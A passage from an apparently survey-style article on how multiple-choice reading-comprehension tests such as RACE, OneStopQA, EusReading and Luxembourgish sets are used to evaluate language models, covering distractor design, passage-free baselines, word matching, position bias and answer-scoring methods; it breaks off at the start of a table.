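*LuxDiagRC* (Friezas Gonçalves, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2026) used STARC to write 640 questions on 16 short stories from Luxembourgish school textbooks. Four native speakers first marked the features of the texts that tend to trouble learners, such as French loanwords, idioms and split verbs. Every critical span had to contain at least three of these features and every distractor span at least one, so that a teacher could trace a wrong answer to a likely cause.

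Their worked example is about pupils who could not keep up in class and met at a friend's house to piece together their notes. The question is how they solve the problem. The key is that they sit together and help each other, and the misunderstanding is that they sit "am brill" doing a puzzle. Brill is a place in Luxembourg, but a German speaker may think of *Brille* (glasses), a false friend, meaning a word that looks familiar from another language but means something else. The text also uses "puzzle pieces" as a metaphor for the notes. A pupil who chooses this option may be reading Luxembourgish as if it were German.

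The other two options are weaker. One says that the pupils cannot write that fast and the other that they don't want to. Neither is a way of solving a problem, so a candidate can dismiss both without reading the story. The key is also the longest option, with eight Luxembourgish words against six, six and four. One example doesn't prove that the other 639 items have these faults, but a pretest would have caught them. The team hasn't run one and leaves trials with learners to future work. A senior annotator checked the questions for redundancy, but the team measured agreement between annotators only for the language features.

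In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) had two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, write three-option items for news texts from a B1 German course. For ten of the texts, six native German speakers compared the generated items with the course's own. GPT-4's items got the top rating 84 times out of 180, more often than the human-written ones, but they were easier to guess without the text. The ratings had no clear relation to how guessable an item was, so asking people to rate items does not reveal this fault.

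This was partly because the models tended to ask about events in the news, which a well-informed reader may already know about, while the course writers more often asked what the text says about them. Some items were also impossible to answer properly, most often because the key was wrong. This was especially common with Llama 2, which sometimes wrote three false options and marked one as correct. Other items had options that paraphrased the text so loosely that readers could disagree about whether they were true. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the study is still a good reason to pretest machine-written items.

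### Do the same distractors tempt models?

Exam writers base distractors on errors that learners make for reasons such as their first language, a small vocabulary or a shortage of time. Not all of these reasons apply to a model, but some may. For example, a model trained on far more German than Luxembourgish could well choose *Brill*. Friezas Gonçalves and colleagues suggest testing models on their set but report no results.

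*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models of very different sizes with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random choice among the wrong answers. The smallest models did this almost as often as the largest and make plenty of mistakes, so Liu and colleagues propose them as a cheap source of distractors. Only 285 of the questions were about reading, and the rest covered subjects such as biology and mathematics.

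Chen and colleagues found much the same with reading items alone. They gave the Cambridge items to 42 models, each under four prompts, and counted which distractors the models chose. The distractor that models chose most often was also the one that candidates chose most often on 53.9% of the 501 comparable items, against 34.9% for random choice.

In a stricter test, Säuberli and colleagues asked whether 18 models could match the share of candidates who chose each option. The large models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so the researchers first adjusted the probabilities to resemble the candidates' choices as closely as possible. They then compared the models with a baseline that assumes the same share of candidates answer every item correctly and the rest split evenly among the distractors. Only a few very large models beat it, and only on the B1 items. Models seem somewhat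 able to identify the most tempting distractor, but they are bad at estimating how much more tempting it is than the others.

Models are worse at predicting who will be tempted. A good distractor attracts weak candidates more than strong ones, and Chen and colleagues tested whether it also attracts weak models more than strong ones. The correlation between the two patterns was only 0.086. They also prompted 42 models to act as either a weak student with low-level English or a good student. Average accuracy was only 0.56 percentage points lower with the weak-student prompt, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.1% against 96.3%. Real learners at different levels differ by much more, so the prompts did not produce simulated learners.

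OneStopQA also makes it possible to compare the types of mistakes that people and models make. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Berzak and colleagues trained on RACE, chose B in 8.9% of cases, C in 3.0% and D in 2.1%. Human readers' choices followed the same order, which Berzak and colleagues take as a sign of a deeper similarity between human and machine reading. However, people chose C more than twice as often as RoBERTa did. When the model was given the question, it was good at ruling out information from the wrong part of the text, and nearly two thirds of its mistakes were misreadings of the right part.

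Strong models make too few mistakes to show much about which types of distractor work on them. GPT-5.5 got 96.2% of the 793 Cambridge items right, so it made only about 30 mistakes, and some of those may come from faulty items. Distractors can still separate weaker models from each other, and they may be more informative in a language such as Luxembourgish, where even good models make more mistakes.

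## Can a model answer without understanding the passage?

A model can choose the right answer by understanding the passage, by comparing the passage's words with those in the question and options, or by guessing well from the question and options alone. To find out how often the last two methods work, researchers test programs that can't understand the passage or never see it, and count the items they get right. Most of this work uses RACE, so most of the figures below are about English exams for Chinese pupils.

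### Matching words

The extractive shortcut requires only counting the words each option shares with the passage. In the library item, ignoring small words such as "at" and "because", option A shares one word (people), B shares two (work, eight), C shares three (closes, six, weekdays) and D shares none, so the shortcut gives C.

The sliding-window method, which Richardson and colleagues used as a baseline for MCTest, is a more careful form of word matching. For each option, the program joins the question to the option and moves a window of fixed length along the passage. At each position it adds up the weights of the words the window shares with the joined text, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The program chooses the option whose best window has the highest total. Lai and colleagues set the window length by testing different values on RACE's training and development items.

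Adding the question should direct the program to the right part of the passage. Suppose the windows are the two halves of the library sentence, divided at "but", and all words have equal weight. The question shares one word with the first half (library) and two with the second (open, Thursdays). C then scores four in the first half, B scores four in the second, and the correct option scores only three. The program has found the right clause, but its two top-scoring options are both wrong.

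The method scored 32.2% on RACE, where random guessing gets 24.9%. Solving a tenth of the items and guessing the rest would give about the same score. The method did better on the middle-school items (37.3%) than on the high-school ones (30.4%), and much better on MCTest's children's stories (51.5%).

Lai and colleagues also had crowdworkers label 500 RACE questions by what it takes to answer them. Only 15.8% were word-matching questions, in which the question repeats a stretch of the passage and the answer is obvious. Another 19.2% paraphrased one sentence, 59.2% required reasoning over one or more sentences, and 5.8% had no clear answer. In SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are always stretches of the text, 39.8% were word-matching questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2018) found in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies*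 that 87% of the correct answers in RACE do not appear word for word in the passage, which is another reason why matching works badly on it.

One passage in RACE shows how a teacher can write a question that misleads a reader who only matches words. A girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him that she doesn't have enough money to pay for it. She later explains that she had already learned the sender's news from signs on the envelope. One question asks why she handed the letter back. A distractor, that she had no money to pay the postage, is close to her own words, but the correct answer is that she already knew what the letter contained.

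OneStopQA uses the STARC scheme, which builds in this kind of trap. Berzak and colleagues ran their own version of the sliding window on both sets. It scored 33.9% on RACE and 28.2% on OneStopQA, or 26.7% with the window length that worked best on RACE. The Stanford Attentive Reader, an early neural network, scored 42.8% on RACE and 34.3% on OneStopQA. RoBERTa did slightly better on OneStopQA than on RACE (86.0% against 82.9%), so it can't have been getting most of its correct answers by simple matching.

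Neural models can still rely on shared words in less obvious ways. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on RACE and then altered the test items. In one experiment, they scrambled the words of the question and its wrong options and added the result to the end of the passage. A human reader would ignore the gibberish, but BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on the middle-school items and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high-school ones.

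In another experiment, every wrong option was replaced with a scrambled sentence from the passage, so the correct answer was the only option that made sense. BERT still got fewer than half the items right. This may be partly because it had never seen scrambled options in training, but a reader who understood the correct answer is unlikely to have been put off by three strings of nonsense. These results are from 2019, and stronger models may well be immune to the same tricks.

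### Answering from the question and the options

The passage about Alice also has a question that can be answered without reading it, which is whether the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown or Tom thought of using stamps. Anyone who knows a little postal history can choose Hill. Word matching gives the wrong answer to the library item, but someone who never saw the passage would probably choose the correct answer, A, because libraries that open late usually do it for people who work during the day.

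A passage-free baseline measures how often a model can answer questions without the text. Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RACE's questions and options alone, then tested it on RACE and OneStopQA, also without passages. It answered 47.1% of RACE questions correctly and 37.2% of OneStopQA questions. When they removed the questions as well, it scored 40.0% and 34.7%, respectively. The options alone therefore account for most of its lead over chance on RACE.

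It is not clear which features of the options reveal the correct answer. Length explains only a little, since Si and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores about 29% on RACE. Lin, Zou and Ding, in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias*, found that BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called ALBERT consistently preferred some options even when these had nothing to do with the question. A model can learn such preferences from tens of thousands of exam questions by the same kind of writer, but a person who sees one exam cannot.

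People and RoBERTa appear to guess differently when they can't see the passage. Crowdworkers who earned a bonus for each correct guess got about 39% of RACE items and about 32% of OneStopQA items right without the passage. Both the crowdworkers and RoBERTa guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE items. That is about the overlap expected if their correct guesses were independent, since RoBERTa's accuracy without the passage was 47.1% and 0.471 × 0.39 is also 18%.

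Other models have done better than RoBERTa. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained ELECTRA, another language model of that period, on RACE++. It scored 57.3% without the passage and 85.0% with it. The passage-free version also got 54.0% on COSMOSQA, a set of questions about everyday situations that it had not trained on. Habits specific to Chinese exam writers can't explain that result, so the model must have learned something more general about which answers are sensible.

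Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, repeated the test on DREAM, a set of dialogues with three-option questions from English exams for Chinese learners. The passage-free model scored 46.1%, compared with 33.3% for chance and 86.0% for the full model. The passage-free model's lead over chance was much smaller than on RACE++, which may be partly because the model hadn't trained on DREAM.

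Much of a model's ability to answer without the passage depends on having options to choose from. On SQuAD, where the model has to produce the answer itself, four small models from the OLMo family answered only about 2% to 6% of the questions correctly without the paragraph, according to *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025). Many people could pick the answer to a question about a particular Wikipedia paragraph from a list of four, though few could give it from memory.

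The wording of the options also affects whether a model can guess the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) compares two sets of law exam questions. When each option was a complete legal statement, models could often find the correct answer with the question hidden. The same models did no better than chance on 1,655 questions from Swiss university exams, where the options only referred to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"). Options in reading exams are nearly always complete statements or phrases, so models may also be able to find the correct answer from the options alone.

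### Current models without the passage

RoBERTa and ELECTRA are now outdated, and both were specially trained to guess. Current models get no such training, only an instruction to answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven current models 380 RACE questions with and without the passage. Without it, most scored between 47% and 56%. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 67.4%.

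| Year | Model | Questions | Without passage | With passage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RoBERTa | RACE | 47.1% | 82.9% | Berzak and colleagues |
| 2020 | RoBERTa | OneStopQA | 37.2% | 86.0% | Berzak and colleagues |
| 2022 | ELECTRA | RACE++ | 57.3% | 85.0% | Liusie and colleagues |
| 2023 | ELECTRA | DREAM (chance 33.3%) | 46.1% | 86.0% | Raina and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-8B | RACE, 380 items | 47.1% | 86.6% | Eltahir and colleagues |
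| 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | RACE, 380 items | 48.2% | 91.8% | Eltahir and colleagues |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | RACE, 380 items | 56.1% | 95.8% | Eltahir and colleagues |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | RACE, 380 items | 67.4% | 96.3% | Eltahir and colleagues |

With only 380 questions, a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance, but Gemini 3.8 Flash leads by too much for chance to explain. It may have more world knowledge or be better at predicting which answer a teacher would want. It may also have memorized some of the questions, because RACE has been public since 2017. Eltahir and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores might be higher in normal use.

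They also screened RACE with three models that did not see the passages, and counted a question as guessable if at least two of the three got it right. Random guessing would mark 15.6% of questions as guessable, but the screen marked 64.4%. That is surprisingly high, because none of the three models scored above 56.1% on the 380 questions without the passage. The screen may have covered a different and easier selection of RACE questions, so the passage-free scores in the table are the safer evidence.

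Models that see the passage can still score higher by ruling out bad options. To measure this, Eltahir and colleagues put all 16 options from four questions on the same passage into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This should not lower the score of a model that recognises the right answer, provided that no other option also fits. But a model that relied on ruling out three poor options now has to rule out fifteen, many of which sound right for a different question.

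Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 96.3% on the original items to 92.9% on the pooled ones, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 89.5% to 63.7%. Some of the loss may come from options that correctly answer two questions. But the gap between the models grew from seven points to 29, so ordinary RACE scores understate how far the small model trails the strong one.

### How sure a guesser is

An average over a whole test doesn't reveal which items are at fault. Liusie and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that the passage-free model assigns to the options of each item. They turned these into an effective number of options,

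N = 2^H, where H = −(sum of P(y) × log₂ P(y) over all options y).

The effective number of options is N = 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities the model gives the options without seeing the passage. If the model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4, so the item works as its writer intended. If the model is certain of one option, N is 1. If it gives the correct answer 0.7 and each wrong option 0.1, then H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 and N is about 2.6, so its uncertainty is equivalent to guessing among two to three equally likely options.

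A low N shows only that the model is confident, and it can be confident in a wrong answer. On RACE++, though, the model was right more often when it was more confident. Liusie and colleagues first adjusted the probabilities, because the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about five percentage points.

They also estimated how much the passage helps with each item. The mutual information between the answer and the passage is the drop in entropy when the model gets the passage:

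I = H(without passage) − H(with passage).

If giving the model the passage changes the probabilities in the example to 0.97 for the key and 0.01 for each distractor, H falls from 1.36 to 0.24, so the passage has supplied 1.12 bits out of a possible 2. Examiners want items with high mutual information, because the reader is unsure before reading and sure afterwards. On a few items the mutual information was negative. The passage-free model did badly on these, typically because the passage contradicts what general knowledge would suggest. These items are good tests of reading, but a rule that kept only items with high mutual information would discard them.

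To compare these results with human performance, three graduate students answered the 100 questions on which the passage-free model was most confident and the 100 on which it was least confident, without seeing any passage. They got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second. On another selection of questions, seeing the passage raised their accuracy by about 70 percentage points where mutual information was high and by less than 25 where it was low.

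This finding and that of Berzak and colleagues, whose human guessers and model shared no more correct guesses than chance would produce, can both be right, because Liusie and colleagues picked items from the extremes. If those items came from RACE++, whose test set has 5,642 questions, the surest 100 are fewer than 2% of it. People and models seem to agree about obviously guessable items and to differ on the rest. Liusie and colleagues also acknowledge that their volunteers were well-educated adults. A twelve-year-old learner might not know the facts that gave these answers away.

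### Removing parts of the passage

A finer test removes only part of the passage. STARC marks the critical span for each question, meaning the words a reader needs to answer it, so Berzak and colleagues could delete only those words. RoBERTa's accuracy on OneStopQA then dropped from 86.0% to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above its accuracy with no passage. When they deleted everything except the critical span, it scored 87.3%. The model therefore relied on the same text that a human reader would need, which is good evidence that it wasn't answering from stray words elsewhere in the passage.

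RoBERTa still got 68.8% on OneStopQA and 60.8% on RACE when given the passage without the question. A model can often answer correctly this way by choosing the option that the passage supports, which takes some understanding of the text. Without the question, RoBERTa chose C, the distractor based on a different part of the text, 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% when it had the question. The library item shows why, since options A and C are both true according to the passage and only the question about Thursdays rules out C.

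Nobody has marked critical spans in RACE, so researchers have used less precise methods. Raina and colleagues gave a model only the first part of each passage and varied the length of that part. On RACE++, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of the passage the model was given. The same would happen if each question depended on one sentence and these sentences were spread evenly through the passages, because the first half of the text would contain the right sentence half of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that every question depends on the whole text.

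Si and colleagues trained one BERT model on RACE passages with the words in random order and another on questions and options with no passages, then tested both on normal, complete items.

| Training material | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Normal passages | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| Passages with scrambled words | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| No passages | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| No passages and no questions | 41.9% | 45.3% |

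They concluded that BERT doesn't need correct syntax to solve these tests, but the results support a weaker claim. The model trained on scrambled passages lost 8 to 12 points, so word order did matter, though less than the words themselves. This model was also tested on normal passages, and BERT had learned about word order from ordinary text before it was trained on RACE, so it may still have used grammar during the test.

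### Is prior knowledge part of reading?

One could object that none of this is a fault in the tests, because people also bring knowledge to a text, and a reader who expects a library to open late for working people is reading well. Testers argued about this long before language models existed. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Higher scorers tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions from hard passages tended to be hard even without the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task largely measures things other than reading comprehension.

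The SAT's makers then studied how students answered questions without the passage. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave only the questions to verbally able pupils at eight secondary schools and asked them about their methods. The pupils mostly looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the passage's theme from the whole set of questions and options. These methods also worked better than the others. Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 pupils did worse than 10,000 who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some items. The gap would probably have been larger if the two groups had been equally able.

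Freedle and Kostin (1994) defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply from Katz's side, they tried to predict each item's difficulty from 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. This is reasonable evidence for the test, although the passage features had an advantage in this kind of analysis because there were more than twice as many of them.

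*Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) defends the test even though students can answer some questions without the passage. Students without the passage guessed correctly more often when they saw more of its questions, because each question gave clues to the others. Freedle and Kostin argued that these students were looking for a coherent theme, much as readers of the passage do. If so, their success would come partly from the skill the test is meant to measure.

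Models may do something similar. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave reasoning models only the answer options, without the question. The models' written reasoning showed that they sometimes inferred the missing question, and Balepur and colleagues argue that this kind of success is not always a flaw. In most passage-free tests of RACE, models have less information than the SAT pupils, since they get one question at a time.

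The objection holds for knowledge that a reader combines with the text. Lai and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists a park's hours as 8 am to 5 pm and a question about how many hours a day it is open. The reader needs both the passage and arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found that 82% of the middle-school items that all of their models got wrong required knowledge of this broad kind, such as common sense, arithmetic or the ability to recognise a paraphrase. A passage-free baseline doesn't count against such items, because answering them still requires the passage.

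It does count against items like the one about Rowland Hill, which can be answered from prior knowledge without the text. Such items are a bigger problem when testing models than when testing learners. Exam writers can assume that most fifteen-year-olds in China have never heard of Hill, but a model trained on much of the internet has been trained on text about him. An item that fairly tests the reading of the students it was written for can therefore be a poor test of a model's reading.

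### Why the two scores should not be subtracted

The difference between a model's scores with and without the passage may not measure how much it relies on reading. Berzak and colleagues come close to treating it that way when they write that 22% of RoBERTa's performance on RACE could in principle be due to patterns in questions and answers. The figure is the passage-free score of 47.1% minus the chance score of 25%.

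Säuberli and Clematide call the difference between accuracy with and without the text "text informativity", and use it to compare sets of questions. When people answered their German items, the text raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for the course's own questions and by 19 for those written by Llama 2. But this difference measures the average benefit of having the text, which can be much smaller than the share of items on which a reader uses it.

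A model's score with the passage minus its score without it equals G − L, where G is the share of items it gets right only with the passage and L is the share it gets right only without it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes this for a similar comparison. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% with the passage and 67.4% without it, a difference of 28.9 points. It got only 3.7% of the items wrong with the passage, so L is at most 3.7% and G is between 28.9% and 32.6%. RoBERTa's difference was 35.8 points and it got 17.1% of the items wrong with the passage, so its G could be anywhere from 35.8% to 52.9%.

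Gemini 3.8 Flash answered at least 63.7% of the items correctly both with and without the passage. The scores don't show whether it ignored the passage on these items or read it and found what it expected. Luck also inflates the passage-free score. By the formula for blind guessing, RoBERTa's 47.1% corresponds to knowing the answer to 29.5% of the items and guessing another 17.6% correctly. It needed the passage for those lucky guesses as much as for the items it missed.

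RoBERTa's two scores also come from two different models, one trained with passages and one without. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore treats this kind of baseline as evidence about the dataset. The baseline shows that the questions contain clues, but not whether a model with the full text uses them.

A better test is to change the text. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It takes examples that a model could solve from one part alone and edits the other part so that the right answer changes. Models given the full input mostly changed their answers too, even though many clues in their training data would have let them ignore the context. In the library item, one could replace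 "people can come after work" with "a reading group can meet there". The correct answer would then be D, and a model that relied on general knowledge would still choose A.

A passage-free score at chance does not prove that a test is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some shortcuts only appear when the model has the whole item. Word matching is one of these, so a test needs a word-matching baseline as well as a passage-free one. If every correct answer copied a sentence from its passage and the distractors were equally plausible, a passage-free model could only guess, but the sliding window would get nearly every question right.

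Some researchers remove items that models can answer with part of the input missing. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags an item when most of three models can answer it without the question, because a single model's result is noisier. Filtering doesn't always bring other models down to chance. After Eltahir and colleagues removed half the questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, a model not used in the filtering still got 33% of the rest right without the article, compared with 25% for chance. They didn't filter RACE, because too few questions per passage would have been left.

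Such losses would do even more harm to a set as small as EusReading, which has 352 items. Its users would do better to keep every item and publish the passage-free score next to the full one, which only takes a second run without the passages. None of the experiments in this section used the Basque, Spanish or Luxembourgish exams. Passage-free scores on those exams might well be lower than on RACE, because a model has to understand a question in Basque before general knowledge can help it.

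## Do the order of the options and the scoring method change the result?

If B is the correct answer to 30% of the items on a four-option test, a model that always answers B scores 30%, five points above chance, without using the passage, the question or the options. Few models do this, but many favour one letter or one place in the list when they are unsure of the answer, which researchers call position bias.

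### How often each letter is the key

The tables describing RACE (Lai and colleagues) and EusReading (Etxaniz and colleagues) give the number of items and options and the length of the texts, but not how often each letter is the correct answer. Both sets are free to download with their answer keys, so anyone can count. The correct answers to the five questions about Alice and her letter are A, D, A, B and C, so a model that always answered A would get two of the five right.

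Even if exam writers had placed the correct answers at random, the most common letter would be correct for about 28% of EusReading's 352 items and just under 26% of the 4,934 items in RACE's test set. A larger share would probably come from the teachers' habits in placing answers, or from the filter that dropped an answer when two OCR programs disagreed. If the programs disagreed more often about a B than about an A, the filter would have removed more Bs.

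On the 900 Basque questions in Belebele, a reading test that exists in 122 language variants, an older multilingual model called mGPT scored exactly 25.00%, or 225 right answers. It may have given the same letter every time, which would produce this score if the correct answers were split evenly among the letters. Random guessing would produce exactly 225 right answers only about 3% of the time, but one score is weak evidence.

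Uneven keys also affect the scores of models that can read. Suppose a model can answer a fraction p of the items and always picks the same letter for the rest. If that letter is the key to a fraction q of those other items, the expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.6, the expected accuracy is 70% if the keys are balanced (q = 0.25), 72% if q = 0.3 and 68% if q = 0.2. Two models that can answer the same share of items can therefore score four points apart because one defaults to B and the other to D.

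### Rotating the options

Rotation testing reveals when a model favors options in certain positions. The tester asks each four-option item four times, each time moving every option down one place and the last option to the top. An item counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four orders.

In the library item, the correct answer, that working people can use the library, starts at A, so a model that always answers A gets it right. The three rotations then put the reading group, the weekday closing time and the staff who finish at eight at A. The model is right in only one of the four orders, so it gets no credit for the item. A model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise always picks the same letter therefore scores 70% on an ordinary test with balanced keys and 60% under rotation.

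Averaging accuracy over the four orders is a milder alternative. It removes the effect of an uneven answer key, because each correct answer appears once under each letter. But the model still gets credit for a quarter of the items it doesn't know, so its average is 70%.

A rotation score is never higher than the average score across the four orders, and occasional slips can lower it considerably. If a model answers each item correctly 97% of the time, and its errors in the four orders are independent, it gets all four right on only 88.5% of items. An item fails the rotation test if any of its four answers is wrong, so the share of failed items is at most four times the average error rate. A model that averages 96.3%, which is what Gemini 3.8 Flash scored on RACE in a single order, must therefore have a rotation score between 85.2% and 96.3%.

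Rotating the options doesn't catch a model that guesses from their content. A model that picks "working people" because libraries usually open late for them will pick it wherever it appears. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested this on 400 law questions by hiding the question and placing the correct answer at each of the four letters in turn. For all three models, the average score over the four placements was within 2.2 percentage points of the score in the original order. Their success without the question came from the wording of the options, so a rotation test can't replace a passage-free baseline.

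### How much the order matters to current models

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated two causes of position bias. A model can favour a letter, such as A, before it considers any option, or it can favour a place in the list, such as the last. The study found that the preference for letters was the main cause, while the preference for places varied with the model and the task. It also introduced PriDe, a method that estimates how much a model favours each letter and corrects its answers for that preference.

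*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that found performance gaps of about 13% to 85% when the options were reordered. In the paper's own experiment, on a three-option test of social bias, using one fixed order changed the average rate at which the model declined to answer by only 0.21 points. However, the model switched between answering and declining on 7.8% of the items when the options moved.

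An average score can also hide a model's bias for or against certain letters when the answer key is balanced. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of the four letters in turn and found that some models avoided D. The ordinary scores were still very close to the average over the four placements because each letter was correct about equally often.

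The largest recent measurement is *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which rotated the options of 12 benchmarks, including RACE's middle-school test items, for 41 open models released in 2024 and 2025. On the tests with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer was at the model's best letter than at its worst. For 15.4% of the pairs of models, the ranking depended on the rotation.

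One of their examples is a school science question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, it still gave "heat" a probability of 0.32 to 0.44, but its preference for A raised option A to 0.56 to 0.68. Ok and colleagues found that answers generally changed on items where the two leading options were close in probability, and that more accurate models changed their answers less often.

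They also compared two remedies. PriDe narrowed the average gap between letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points but hardly reduced the share of items on which the answer changed. The other remedy asks each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest product. It narrowed the gap to 8.2 points, and answers changed on far fewer items, but about two in five of the answers it stabilised were wrong. Results for these remedies therefore need to be reported together with accuracy.

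Stronger models seem less affected, at least in English. Ok and colleagues gave three recent OpenAI models 535 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, then repeated each question with the options in the same order and in rotated orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed more answers when the options moved (21.0%) than when they didn't (16.8%). Much of the apparent position bias in such models may therefore be ordinary variation between replies.

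The results differ in other languages. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, on MMLU in English and translated into four other languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst placements when the prompt told the models to think step by step.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
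|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend is rough. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B is steady in four languages but very unsteady in Arabic. Reasoning has a clearer effect. Asking the models to think step by step, rather than answer immediately, narrowed the English gap for six of the eight tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier still in its thinking mode, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

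Solved examples in the prompt can make the bias worse. When Li and colleagues added five, the gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For EusReading, Etxaniz and colleagues gave each model only one solved example, because more would not have fitted into most models' input. With only one correct answer's letter to see, unsure models may have been nudged towards that letter.

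Neither study tested Basque or Luxembourgish, and both mostly used short knowledge questions instead of passages. Since models rely on the position of the options when they are uncertain, the bias is probably larger in languages they handle poorly.

### Three ways to read off an answer

A researcher can score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the option letters or to the full text of each option, or by letting it write a reply and extracting the answer.

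One scoring method shows the model the passage, the question and the lettered options, then checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. Ok and colleagues tested their open models this way. Comparing letters takes little compute and always yields an answer, but a model's preference for certain letters can directly affect the result, and the model has no chance to reason before answering.

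Comparing the options' full texts avoids relying on their letters but makes the result depend on their length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it shrinks with every word. In OneStopQA's question about the 1961 drugs convention, the correct answer has five words and one distractor has thirteen. If a model gave every word a probability of one half, the correct answer would be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as the distractor, regardless of the passage. In the Luxembourgish question about missing notes, the correct answer is the longest option, so this method would put it at a disadvantage.

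Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probability over the words. In the example above, this would give the two options equal scores. But the correction can end up favoring long options, because the later words of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average.

Extracting the answer from a written reply is the closest to how people use these models and lets the models reason first, but it needs a rule for finding the answer. When Ok and colleagues asked for reasoning, their program took the last explicit answer in the text or, if there was none, the last letter standing alone. If it found neither, the item was left out of that model's results. Other researchers count such a reply as wrong. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 items right, gets 20 wrong and gives 20 unreadable replies scores 60% if the unreadable replies count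 as wrong and 75% if they are left out.

Etxaniz and colleagues scored open models and OpenAI's models differently on EusReading. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, which were presumably letters, since the solved example in the prompt ends with one. They instructed OpenAI's models to reply with a single letter. This difference cannot explain the gap between GPT-4 Turbo (75.85%) and the best Basque model, Latxa 70B (50.57%). But GPT-3.5 Turbo (36.65%) and Mixtral, an open model (37.50%), are only three items apart, and a few replies in the wrong form would be enough to reverse their order.

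### The near-zero scores in Luxembourgish

Lothritz and Cabot scored all 45 models on their written replies. They listed the possible answers in brackets, separated by commas and without letter labels, and told the model to write out only the option it chose. They corrected small typing errors in the replies and treated a reply as invalid if it differed greatly from every option or could match more than one.

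All 15 models in the middle size group, which have 22 to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored between 0% and 2.6% on the 155 reading questions. Smaller and larger versions of the same models did far better.

| Model family | Small version | Mid-sized version | Large version |
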